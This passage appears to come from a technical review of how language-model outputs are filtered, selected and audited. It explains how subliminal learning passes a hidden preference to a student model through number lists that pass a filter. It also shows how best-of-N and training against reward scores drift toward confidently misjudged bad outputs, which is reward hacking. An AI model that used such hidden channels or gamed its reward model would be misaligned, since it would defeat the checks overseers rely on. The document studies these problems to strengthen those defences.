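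Synthetic datasets used in practice have subtler problems of this kind. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reviews evidence that machine-written text can amplify biases, and that models trained on it can gradually lose the ability to represent rare events. Examining the remaining texts one at a time would not reveal that rare events are missing.

*BhashaKritika* measures bias across a collection of text by testing how strongly it associates certain groups of words with others, where zero means no difference. For religious bias in Hindi textbook-style writing, the effect size was 1.43 in the source web documents and 1.14 in the synthetic text, so much of the association remained. A single textbook passage can add to this pattern even if it is accurate and inoffensive.

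### Traits passed on through numbers

The most surprising defect of this kind comes from *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. They found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main experiment:

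1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model but never sees the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

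The student names the teacher's animal more often than before training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that number lists gave the strongest effect.

The filter in step 3 works as intended, since every accepted list contains only numbers. The preference seems to be transmitted through small differences in which digits the teacher chooses. These are hard to detect in a single list. Suppose, as an invented example, that the instruction makes a teacher write the digit 7 in 10.5% of positions instead of 10%. A list of ten three-digit numbers then contains 3.15 sevens on average instead of 3, while chance alone moves the count up or down by about 1.6. A classifier that counted sevens would have an AUC of about 0.53, barely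 better than guessing. Over 10,000 lists, however, the total would be 31,500 instead of 30,000, a difference of about nine times the typical chance variation. A student trained on all of the lists can therefore learn a pattern that is too weak to detect in any one of them.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, it appeared for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

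Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals but concluded that it is fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the method's "rank". Each student learned from 10,000 lists. Before training, Qwen named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows how often it did so after training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves.

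| LoRA rank | Same system prompt in training and testing | No system prompt in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The system prompt here is a standard opening instruction that tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. Leaving it out of the test removed most of the effect. Training all the model's weights instead of using LoRA also removed it, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. With a different system prompt, however, the share of wolf answers reached 98%. These figures count only answers that contain the word "wolf", so they leave out "wolverine", which students of teachers with a preference for wolves often named.

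Researchers disagree about whether the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the starting weights must match because otherwise the two models would not connect the same number patterns to the same preference. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), published two months later, varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. Shared weights may still make transfer more likely.

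So far, most experiments concern harmless preferences, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that many ordinary training runs would not pass these on. Where transfer happens, stricter filtering of individual texts is unlikely to stop it, so developers have to look for it in the trained model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares each student with a control trained in the same way on outputs from a model that had no special instruction. This comparison can miss transfer if it covers only the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits instead, so a student whose teacher loved emerald might favour a different colour.

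## What happens when outputs are optimised against the filter's score?

A filter treats all accepted outputs alike, however high they score. Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring output, and training a generator against the score pushes it to produce outputs that score as high as possible. Both methods favour the top of the score range, where a few bad outputs that the classifier confidently mistakes for good ones can determine what is returned or learned.

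### The highest score and a fixed threshold

Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-N returns such an output whenever at least one appears among the N draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% for best-of-10 and 63% for best-of-1,000. A filter with a fixed threshold that accepts 20% of outputs returns such an output 0.5% of the time (0.001 ÷ 0.2), however many outputs the system draws.

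This protection depends on the threshold staying unchanged. If the developer raises it until the filter accepts only 0.2% of outputs, half of the accepted outputs will be these high-scoring mistakes.

Iyengar gives a formula for the precision of best-of-N when scores fall into bands. R is the share of outputs that score in a given band or lower, and R′ is the share that score below the band. The highest of N scores falls in that band with probability R^N − R′^N. The precision is the sum, over all bands, of this probability times the share of the band's outputs that are good.

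In the example, suppose that the top 0.1% of outputs are all bad, 90% of the next 19.9% are good, and 20% of the remaining 80% are good. Best-of-N then gives these results:

| N | Good outputs returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 81.6% |
| 25 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% |

As N grows, the highest score almost always falls in the top band, so the precision of best-of-N converges to that band's precision, which is zero here. Resampling with the fixed threshold gives 89.6% precision and takes five draws on average.

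Coarser scores would also prevent the decline. If the classifier gave the top 20% of outputs the same score and the system broke ties at random, best-of-N would rise steadily towards 89.6%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when every output is either good or bad, best-of-N can get worse with more draws only if the ROC curve is not concave. The curve in this example starts flat along the horizontal axis because the highest-scoring outputs are all bad. That flat stretch covers only about 0.15% of the bad outputs, so an ordinary test set could easily miss it.

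### Early experiments

Cobbe et al. (2021) saw this reversal with a trained classifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a second model to predict these labels and used its scores for best-of-N selection.

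With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved as the number of solutions generated per problem rose to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The labels may have contributed, since they marked some solutions as correct that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The team used 100 solutions per problem in most tests, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

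Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of outputs. They could then select outputs by their proxy scores and check them against the gold score.

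The gold score first rose and then fell as they selected harder, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original generator, and α and β depend on the reward model. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

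The formula implies that the gain declines slowly after its peak. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at N = 100, the gain would not reach zero until N was about five million.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the generator's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

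Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score falls short of the proxy score. One is random error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. An output with proxy score s then has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, an output's expected quality is half its score. Stricter selection therefore improves quality by less than the increase in score, but never lowers it.

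The other reason is that selection reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long answers, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline. They used a fixed reward model as the standard of quality, so the experiment leaves out cases where human labellers prefer the wrong output.

### Later evidence on best-of-N

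Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a larger decline on GSM8K than Cobbe and colleagues had. They sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B and chose among them with a reward model trained on human preferences. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

They reduced the decline by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the generator. The network's errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. This training requires no correctness labels. The table shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

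| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty network only on GSM8K answers, so the other two columns show its results on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model therefore selected poorly there, and part of the penalty's benefit came from reducing the reward model's influence. A penalty on unusual answers could also discard good answers written in a rare style, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

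Another approach, soft best-of-N, chooses one of the N outputs at random, favouring those with higher scores. The probability of choosing an output is proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the scores and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test on models that control robots, with N = 75. Without selection, 43.8% of tasks were completed safely, and the better settings raised this by eight to nine percentage points. A very small λ lost most of that gain, and no setting was best for every type of scoring error and both measures of success.

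The best amount of selection can also vary between prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested a small model on film reviews and found that best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, which would make the best N easier to find. This is right if average quality, plotted against the score, also changes direction at most once, but it fails for more complicated patterns. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one output in ten million is good and outscores everything else. The share of good outputs still peaks near N = 25 and falls almost to zero by N = 10,000, but it climbs back to nearly 100% by N = 100 million.

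Few systems will draw 100 million outputs, so a single peak may still be a reasonable working assumption. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the peak. It needs a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true quality, so trusted labels are still necessary.

### How much selection the labels can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the amount of training data limits the gain from selection. In its simplified model, output quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparing M pairs gives information about at most 2M outputs. The best of 2M random outputs lies about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean, so no method of using the comparisons can be expected to do better.

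The selection method imposes its own limit through K, its KL divergence from the original generator. Together these give

expected gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K beyond about ln(pM) brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation.

To test the prediction, they repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises by only about 40% when M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

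ln M fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when added noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. More labels of the same kind therefore allow somewhat harder selection, but with steeply diminishing returns.

### Training on accepted outputs

The difference between a fixed threshold and the highest score also matters in training. The reinforcement learning setup of Dorner and colleagues, described earlier, gives a reward of 1 for each accepted output and a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The best generator in this setup multiplies the original probability of each accepted output by e^(1/β), leaves the probabilities of rejected outputs unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

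Suppose 30% of outputs are good, and the filter accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Accepted and good | Accepted and bad | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 24.0% | 7.0% | 69.0% |
| β = 1 | 42.6% | 12.4% | 45.0% |
| β = 0.2 | 76.3% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| β approaching 0 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0% |

Resampling produces the distribution in the last row. Dorner and colleagues suggest this explains why Xiong and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs can compete with reinforcement learning.

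The trained generator produces good outputs far more often, but the share of bad outputs among those that pass the filter has risen from 7% to 22.6%. Every output now passes, so T and F are both 100% and applying the same filter again changes nothing. A developer who checked the new generator with the old filter would see a 100% acceptance rate, although more than a fifth of the outputs are bad.

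Using the score itself as the reward is riskier than using a fixed threshold, because a threshold gives no extra reward for scoring above it. When the score is the reward, the best generator multiplies each text's probability by e^(score/β). As β approaches zero, it produces only the highest-scoring texts, which are all bad in the one-in-1,000 example.

The threshold doesn't make training safe, though. With no penalty, a generator that repeats one convincing bad output earns the full reward, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Training also changes the generator step by step, so texts that the original would almost never have written can become common. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original generator than best-of-N did for a similar improvement.

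Adding a KL penalty didn't solve the problem. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. This result could depend on the training settings.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a generator directly on people's choices between outputs. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for output length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

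### When filtering prevents decline

A model trained on another model's outputs can end up worse than the model that generated them, a problem known as model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imperfect filter can prevent this.

In one experiment, researchers trained a generator to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its top-ranked answer was correct to within 1% for about 20% of the matrices. For 60% of the matrices, at least one of its top 50 candidates was that accurate. The generator often produced a good answer but did not rank it first, so an outside checker could help by picking it out.

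Feng and colleagues trained new models on generated eigenvalues and, in a second task, on news summaries written by Llama 2. The new models did worse than the generators when the training data was unfiltered, but could do better when it was filtered, even by noisy checkers. A stronger model was not always the better filter, since selecting Llama 2's summaries with Llama 3 gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

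Their theory covers a simpler case, in which a generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes. With unlimited data, the next model learns the task perfectly if the generator's error rate is below

1 ÷ (1 + F/T).

Above this limit, the model learns the opposite of the truth. Below it, Tπ > F(1 − π), so more than half of the accepted labels are correct, and with enough data the model learns the majority pattern.

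We can't assume that 50% precision is enough for text generation. The theorem assumes that errors are equally likely in both classes and that the next model is a simple linear classifier. A language model can learn a recurring flaw alongside correct behaviour, even if the flaw appears in only a tenth of its training data. The theorem's inputs also come from the real distribution, so filtering can't narrow the range of questions as it can when a model writes the questions as well as the answers.

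### When repeated rounds narrow the generator

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a series of generators, each trained only on selected outputs from the one before. A selector sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's score. As K becomes large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), the same as from reinforcement learning on the score with a penalty of β = 1/t, so more rounds act like a weaker penalty.

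The average of e^r rises in every round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. The next table applies this rule to an invented generator with a common good style that scores 1, a rarer good style that scores 0.5, and a convincing bad output that scores 2.

| Rounds | Common good style | Rarer good style | Convincing bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
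| 3 | 67.6% | 9.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 28.4% | 1.5% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 99.7% |

After one round, 97% of outputs are still good, so a developer might reasonably continue. But the rarer style is already becoming less common, and by the fifth round most outputs are bad.

With a fixed threshold, if each generator learned the accepted distribution perfectly, the first round would remove everything the filter rejects and later rounds would change nothing. In practice, each generator makes errors in learning the distribution, and the filter can select from those errors in the next round.

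Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated selection on images, using a classifier trained on ten types of object. When they favoured images that the classifier scored as likely to be aeroplanes, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When they favoured images of any type that the classifier gave high confidence scores, the proportions of the ten types still became increasingly unequal, because some types received higher scores than others. A quality filter could unintentionally remove a style or subject in the same way.

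Mixing real images into every round, so that about a third of each training set was synthetic, kept the types roughly equal, while the average score still rose before levelling off. The corresponding theorem limits how far the generator can drift from the real data if the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs in each choice (below half for a choice between two).

Real data help less when the selection is corrupt. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments in which an attacker manipulated the choices and a limited amount of real data did not protect the generator. An ordinary filter's mistakes are not deliberate, but they can be just as consistent across rounds.

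People's standards may also change as they see more generated text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. If all training data come from users' selections, the system settles on a single output, which depends on which output had the initial advantage. With enough reference data in each round, it instead reaches the same stable mixture from any starting point. A developer who relabels outputs in every round could face a similar problem if the labellers come to accept the generator's typical patterns as normal.

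### Retraining, ensembles and stopping early

Retraining the classifier between rounds can correct mistakes that the generator has begun to exploit, but this requires new labels for the current generator's outputs. Labelling the selected outputs is especially efficient. In the one-in-1,000 example, 100 random outputs would probably contain none of the high-scoring mistakes, while 100 outputs chosen by best-of-1,000 would contain about 63.

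Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to calculate, rather than measure, the benefit of retraining the reward model. If k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, cover a total distance d, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

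The results of Aouad and colleagues are also a reason to collect labels in rounds. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds little to what selection can achieve, so a developer may gain more by saving some of the labelling budget for outputs from later generators.

An ensemble scores each output with several classifiers and can require all of them to approve it. This works well against mistakes that only one classifier makes. But if every member gives high scores to half of the high-scoring mistakes in the one-in-1,000 example, best-of-1,000 still returns a mistake 39% of the time, and best-of-2,000 does so 63% of the time. The ensemble therefore only doubles the number of draws possible at a given risk. Shared mistakes are common among the prompted judges described earlier. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including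 a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Early stopping takes the fewest resources of these remedies, but the proxy score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. The developer needs trusted labels at several values of N or several points in training. In the best-of-N example, stopping at 25 draws gives 87.5% good outputs and stopping at 100 gives 81.4%. Reliably detecting that difference would take several hundred labelled outputs at each setting. Early stopping also doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, so a generator trained on the selected outputs can still learn them.

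## How should a threshold be set and a filter checked?

A developer who can put a number on the harm from each kind of mistake can calculate the threshold that minimises expected harm. Otherwise, the developer can decide what share of bad outputs is tolerable and use labelled data to find a threshold that stays within that limit. Both methods assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones, so the developer also needs to check the filter while it is in use.

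### The threshold that costs least

Suppose accepting a bad output costs a and rejecting a good one costs r. If the classifier is calibrated, an output with score s is good with probability s. Accepting it costs (1 − s)a on average, and rejecting it costs sr, so accepting is cheaper when

s > a ÷ (a + r).

If a wrong acceptance costs four times as much as a wrong rejection, the cut-off is 0.8.

When the scores aren't calibrated, the developer can instead add up the loss from mistakes at each threshold. The table shows these totals for 1,000 outputs from the invented classifier used earlier, with a = 4 and r = 1. The lowest total at each base rate is in bold.

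| Filter | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 3,600 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| T = 0.95, F = 0.30 | 1,085 | 855 | 395 |
| T = 0.80, F = 0.10 | 380 | 340 | **260** |
| T = 0.60, F = 0.05 | 220 | **260** | 340 |
| T = 0.30, F = 0.02 | 142 | 266 | 514 |
| Reject everything | **100** | 300 | 700 |

The best threshold changes with the base rate, even if the classifier and the costs stay the same. At a base rate of 30%, the best filter has T = 0.60. At 70%, that filter rejects too many good outputs and costs 340 instead of 260. At 10%, it costs 220, which is more than rejecting everything.

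On a concave ROC curve, expected loss is lowest where the slope falls to (a ÷ r) × (1 − π) ÷ π. At a base rate (π) of 10%, that slope is 36. The hypothetical classifier's curve is never steeper than 15, so filtering at any threshold would be worse than not filtering.

If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct calibrated scores without new labels for individual outputs. The odds at each score change by the same factor as the base-rate odds. If the share of good outputs rises from 30% to 70%, the odds increase by a factor of about 5.4. An output that scores 0.42 on the old scale is then 80% likely to be good, so the cut-off on that scale drops from 0.8 to 0.42.

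A new generator can also shift the filter's scores, as it did for most of the reward models Iyengar tested, so the developer needs labelled outputs from the new generator to reset the threshold.

These penalties are appropriate for a fixed pool of outputs. In resampling, every rejection requires another draw, whether or not the output was good, so the best threshold also depends on how many attempts remain.

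### Selection with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a way to choose outputs so that, on average, no more than a stated share of those chosen are bad. It works with any classifier, calibrated or not, though with a poor one it will accept few outputs.

The developer labels some of the generator's outputs and splits them into two parts. One part trains the classifier, and the other, the calibration set, shows how highly the finished classifier scores bad outputs. With n calibration outputs, each new output j gets a p-value:

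pⱼ = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high as j) ÷ (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few bad calibration outputs scored as high as the new output. The developer then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m new outputs by p-value, smallest first, and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most αk ÷ m. Here α is the tolerated share of bad outputs.

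This invented example uses 99 calibration outputs, 10 new outputs and α = 20%. The other five new outputs have larger p-values, which also exceed their limits.

| Rank of new output | Bad calibration outputs scoring as high | p-value | Limit, αk ÷ m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Accepted |
| 3 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| 4 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Accepted |
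| 5 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Rejected |

The second output misses its own limit but still passes, because the fourth output meets its limit and the procedure accepts every output ranked above it.

The limits amount to an estimate of how many bad outputs the filter would let through. Six bad calibration outputs score at least as high as the fourth new output. Adding one for caution and scaling from 100 down to 10 gives 0.7 expected bad outputs among the four accepted, or 17.5%. Accepting the fifth as well would raise the estimate to 1.2 out of five, or 24%, which is over the limit.

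Gui and colleagues prove that the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted, known as the false discovery rate, is then at most α. The bound applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share in a single batch can exceed α. A batch with no accepted outputs counts as having no errors.

They tested the method on trivia questions with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Their classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used features such as how well 20 answers to the same question agreed. The error rate stayed within every target they tried. With a 5% target, the filter accepted up to half of LLaMA's good answers but almost none of those from OPT, which answered wrongly about twice as often.

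For comparison, Gui and colleagues asked each model for the probability that its answer was right and accepted answers rated 1 − α or higher. This exceeded the error limit because the models were overconfident, and it also accepted fewer good answers than the conformal method. About 500 labelled answers were enough for the conformal method to work well, 150 of them in the calibration set.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the labels. In a second test, on machine-written chest X-ray reports, an automatic labeller compared each report with a radiologist's, and the report counted as good if the two matched on at least 12 of 14 findings. Gui and colleagues note that such scores can differ from human judgement.

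### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the calibration outputs and each new output are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same generator on the same mix of prompts. It fails if the developer changes the generator or the mix of prompts changes. It can also fail if the new outputs are selected by best-of-N sampling and the calibration outputs are not.

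Even a change of settings can matter. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied a related method that returns a set of possible answers, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight small models with one combination of temperature and numerical precision. When they had calibrated with those settings, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When they had calibrated with other settings, the average was 63.9% for the same models and questions. Some mismatches instead made the sets include the right answer more often than intended.

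In that experiment, the settings directly changed the probabilities that served as scores. A separate classifier that reads only the finished text avoids this problem, but changing the temperature still affects which texts the generator writes.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how a change in the base rate of bad outputs affects a filter. If 20% of calibration outputs are bad but 80% of new ones are, the calibration set underestimates the number of high-scoring bad outputs by a factor of four. A filter meant to keep bad outputs to 10% of those it accepts can then let them reach almost 40%.

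One remedy is to compare new outputs only with the bad calibration outputs, dividing by their number plus one instead of by n + 1. The base rate then no longer matters, as long as bad outputs still have the same distribution of scores. But this takes many bad examples. With 199 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, so for 2,000 new outputs and a 10% target, the procedure must accept at least 100 outputs or none. If the pool contains only a few dozen good outputs, the procedure will usually accept none.

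A few unfamiliar mistakes can also make most of the accepted outputs bad. In an example Choi constructed, 1.5% of bad outputs score above everything in the calibration set, while all the good outputs score low. Even with 999 bad calibration examples and a 10% target, the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted is at least 82%.

The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample from the current population and calibrate on that alone. The guarantee then holds however much the old and new populations differ, as long as the developer hasn't used the sample to train the classifier. Choi tested these methods on simulations and chemical data, not on text, but the proofs don't depend on the kind of data being scored.

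Later methods relax other parts of the original setup:

- *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the method to outputs that arrive one after another. In a test on trivia and reading questions, the average error stayed below the target at every step the researchers checked.
- Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow errors of different sizes, such as the number of wrong findings in a medical report. A developer can limit either the total harm or the average harm per accepted output. The method also covers a known kind of shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't.
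- *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reviews methods that make a stronger promise. One of them, COIN, limits the error rate of the chosen threshold with high probability, and not only on average.

### Sending uncertain outputs to a better checker

A filter with one threshold has to accept or reject every output, including those where the classifier is little better than guessing. With two thresholds, a filter can accept the outputs with the highest scores, reject those with the lowest and send the rest to a slower, more reliable check, such as a human reviewer.

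Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) that this arrangement is best when the scores are calibrated and the more resource-intensive check is always right. For each output, the system picks the action with the lowest expected loss. That loss is (1 − s)a for accepting, sr for rejecting and a fixed v for checking, where s is the score, a is the loss from accepting a bad output and r is the loss from rejecting a good one. The system rejects outputs that score below v ÷ r, accepts those above 1 − v ÷ a, and checks those in between.

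With a = 4, r = 1 and v = 0.2, the system rejects below 0.2 and accepts above 0.95. At the old cut-off of 0.8, accepting or rejecting an output has an expected loss of 0.8, while checking it has a loss of 0.2. As v increases, the middle band narrows, and at v = 0.8 it disappears, leaving the single cut-off.

Kiyani and colleagues show that calibrated scores are useful only if they are also sharp, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. If half of the outputs are good and every output scores 0.5, the system has to check them all, which costs 200 per 1,000 outputs. If a calibrated classifier instead gives half of the outputs 0.02 and the other half 0.98, the system needs no checks, and mistakes cost 50 per 1,000.

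They also designed an algorithm for scores that may not be calibrated. It adjusts both thresholds as results arrive from the resource-intensive check, to keep each kind of error below a chosen rate. It sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring outputs to the same check, because otherwise the system could not detect that it had begun to accept bad outputs.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Checking every proposal solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 intensive checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and using only the quick score solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the quick scores were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 checks each, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when everything was checked. The error limits apply to all decisions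 together, so errors could still be common for one type of prompt.

The check that takes more work can also be automatic. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), language models prompted to act as judges first assessed whether an answer was correct without searching the web. If a judge's assessment was too uncertain, it searched the web and tried again, and if the result was still too uncertain, it gave no verdict. With an error limit of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of its trivia cases without searching.

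Badshah and colleagues chose the two thresholds from labelled examples, using an upper limit on the true error rate instead of the observed rate. The limit holds with 95% confidence for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs and keeping the one that accepts the most cases weakens that guarantee, because some pairs will look good by luck, so they also report a stricter limit that corrects for the number of pairs tried. A simpler safeguard is to choose thresholds on one labelled set and test them on another.

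### Planning from a labelled pilot

The threshold is only one of the choices in a system that resamples. The developer also has to choose a generator, a number of attempts and how much to spend on checking. Iyengar's planning method, mentioned earlier, makes these choices together. It is called SPLIT and has four steps:

1. Draw a small number of outputs, typically 8 to 64, for each of a set of sample prompts.
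2. Label them and record the verifier's scores or verdicts.
3. Estimate how prompt difficulty, T and F vary across prompts.
4. Use the success formula given earlier to predict the result of every available combination, and pick the best one within the budget.

To test the plans, Iyengar used half of the tasks in each dataset for the pilot and the other half for evaluation. The verifiers included unit tests, prompted judges and a language model that scored software patches. In each setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

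On programming-contest problems, the chosen plan fell only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best one, even though the largest forecasting error at each budget averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points. Most of the error affected all the combinations alike, so it didn't change which one ranked first.

Even a small pilot needs many labels. Collecting 32 answers to each of 64 MATH problems requires 2,048 labels, which are cheap with an answer key but expensive with human experts. The pilot also has to represent the system in use. Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest software agents to predict the combined success of many agents, and the forecasts were much too low.

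A pilot should measure F especially carefully. In Bae's tests, directing attempts towards solvable problems still helped when the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but gave almost no benefit when the false acceptance rate was 5%.

### Auditing a filter in use

An audit should use random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs from the current generator. The accepted sample gives the filter's precision, and the rejected sample shows how many good outputs the filter rejects. Combined with the acceptance rate, the two samples also give estimates of T, F and the base rate.

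Suppose a filter accepts 40,000 of 100,000 outputs. Reviewers label 400 accepted outputs and find 20 bad ones, then label 400 rejected outputs and find 60 good ones. Scaling up gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 38,000 | 9,000 | 47,000 |
| Bad | 2,000 | 51,000 | 53,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

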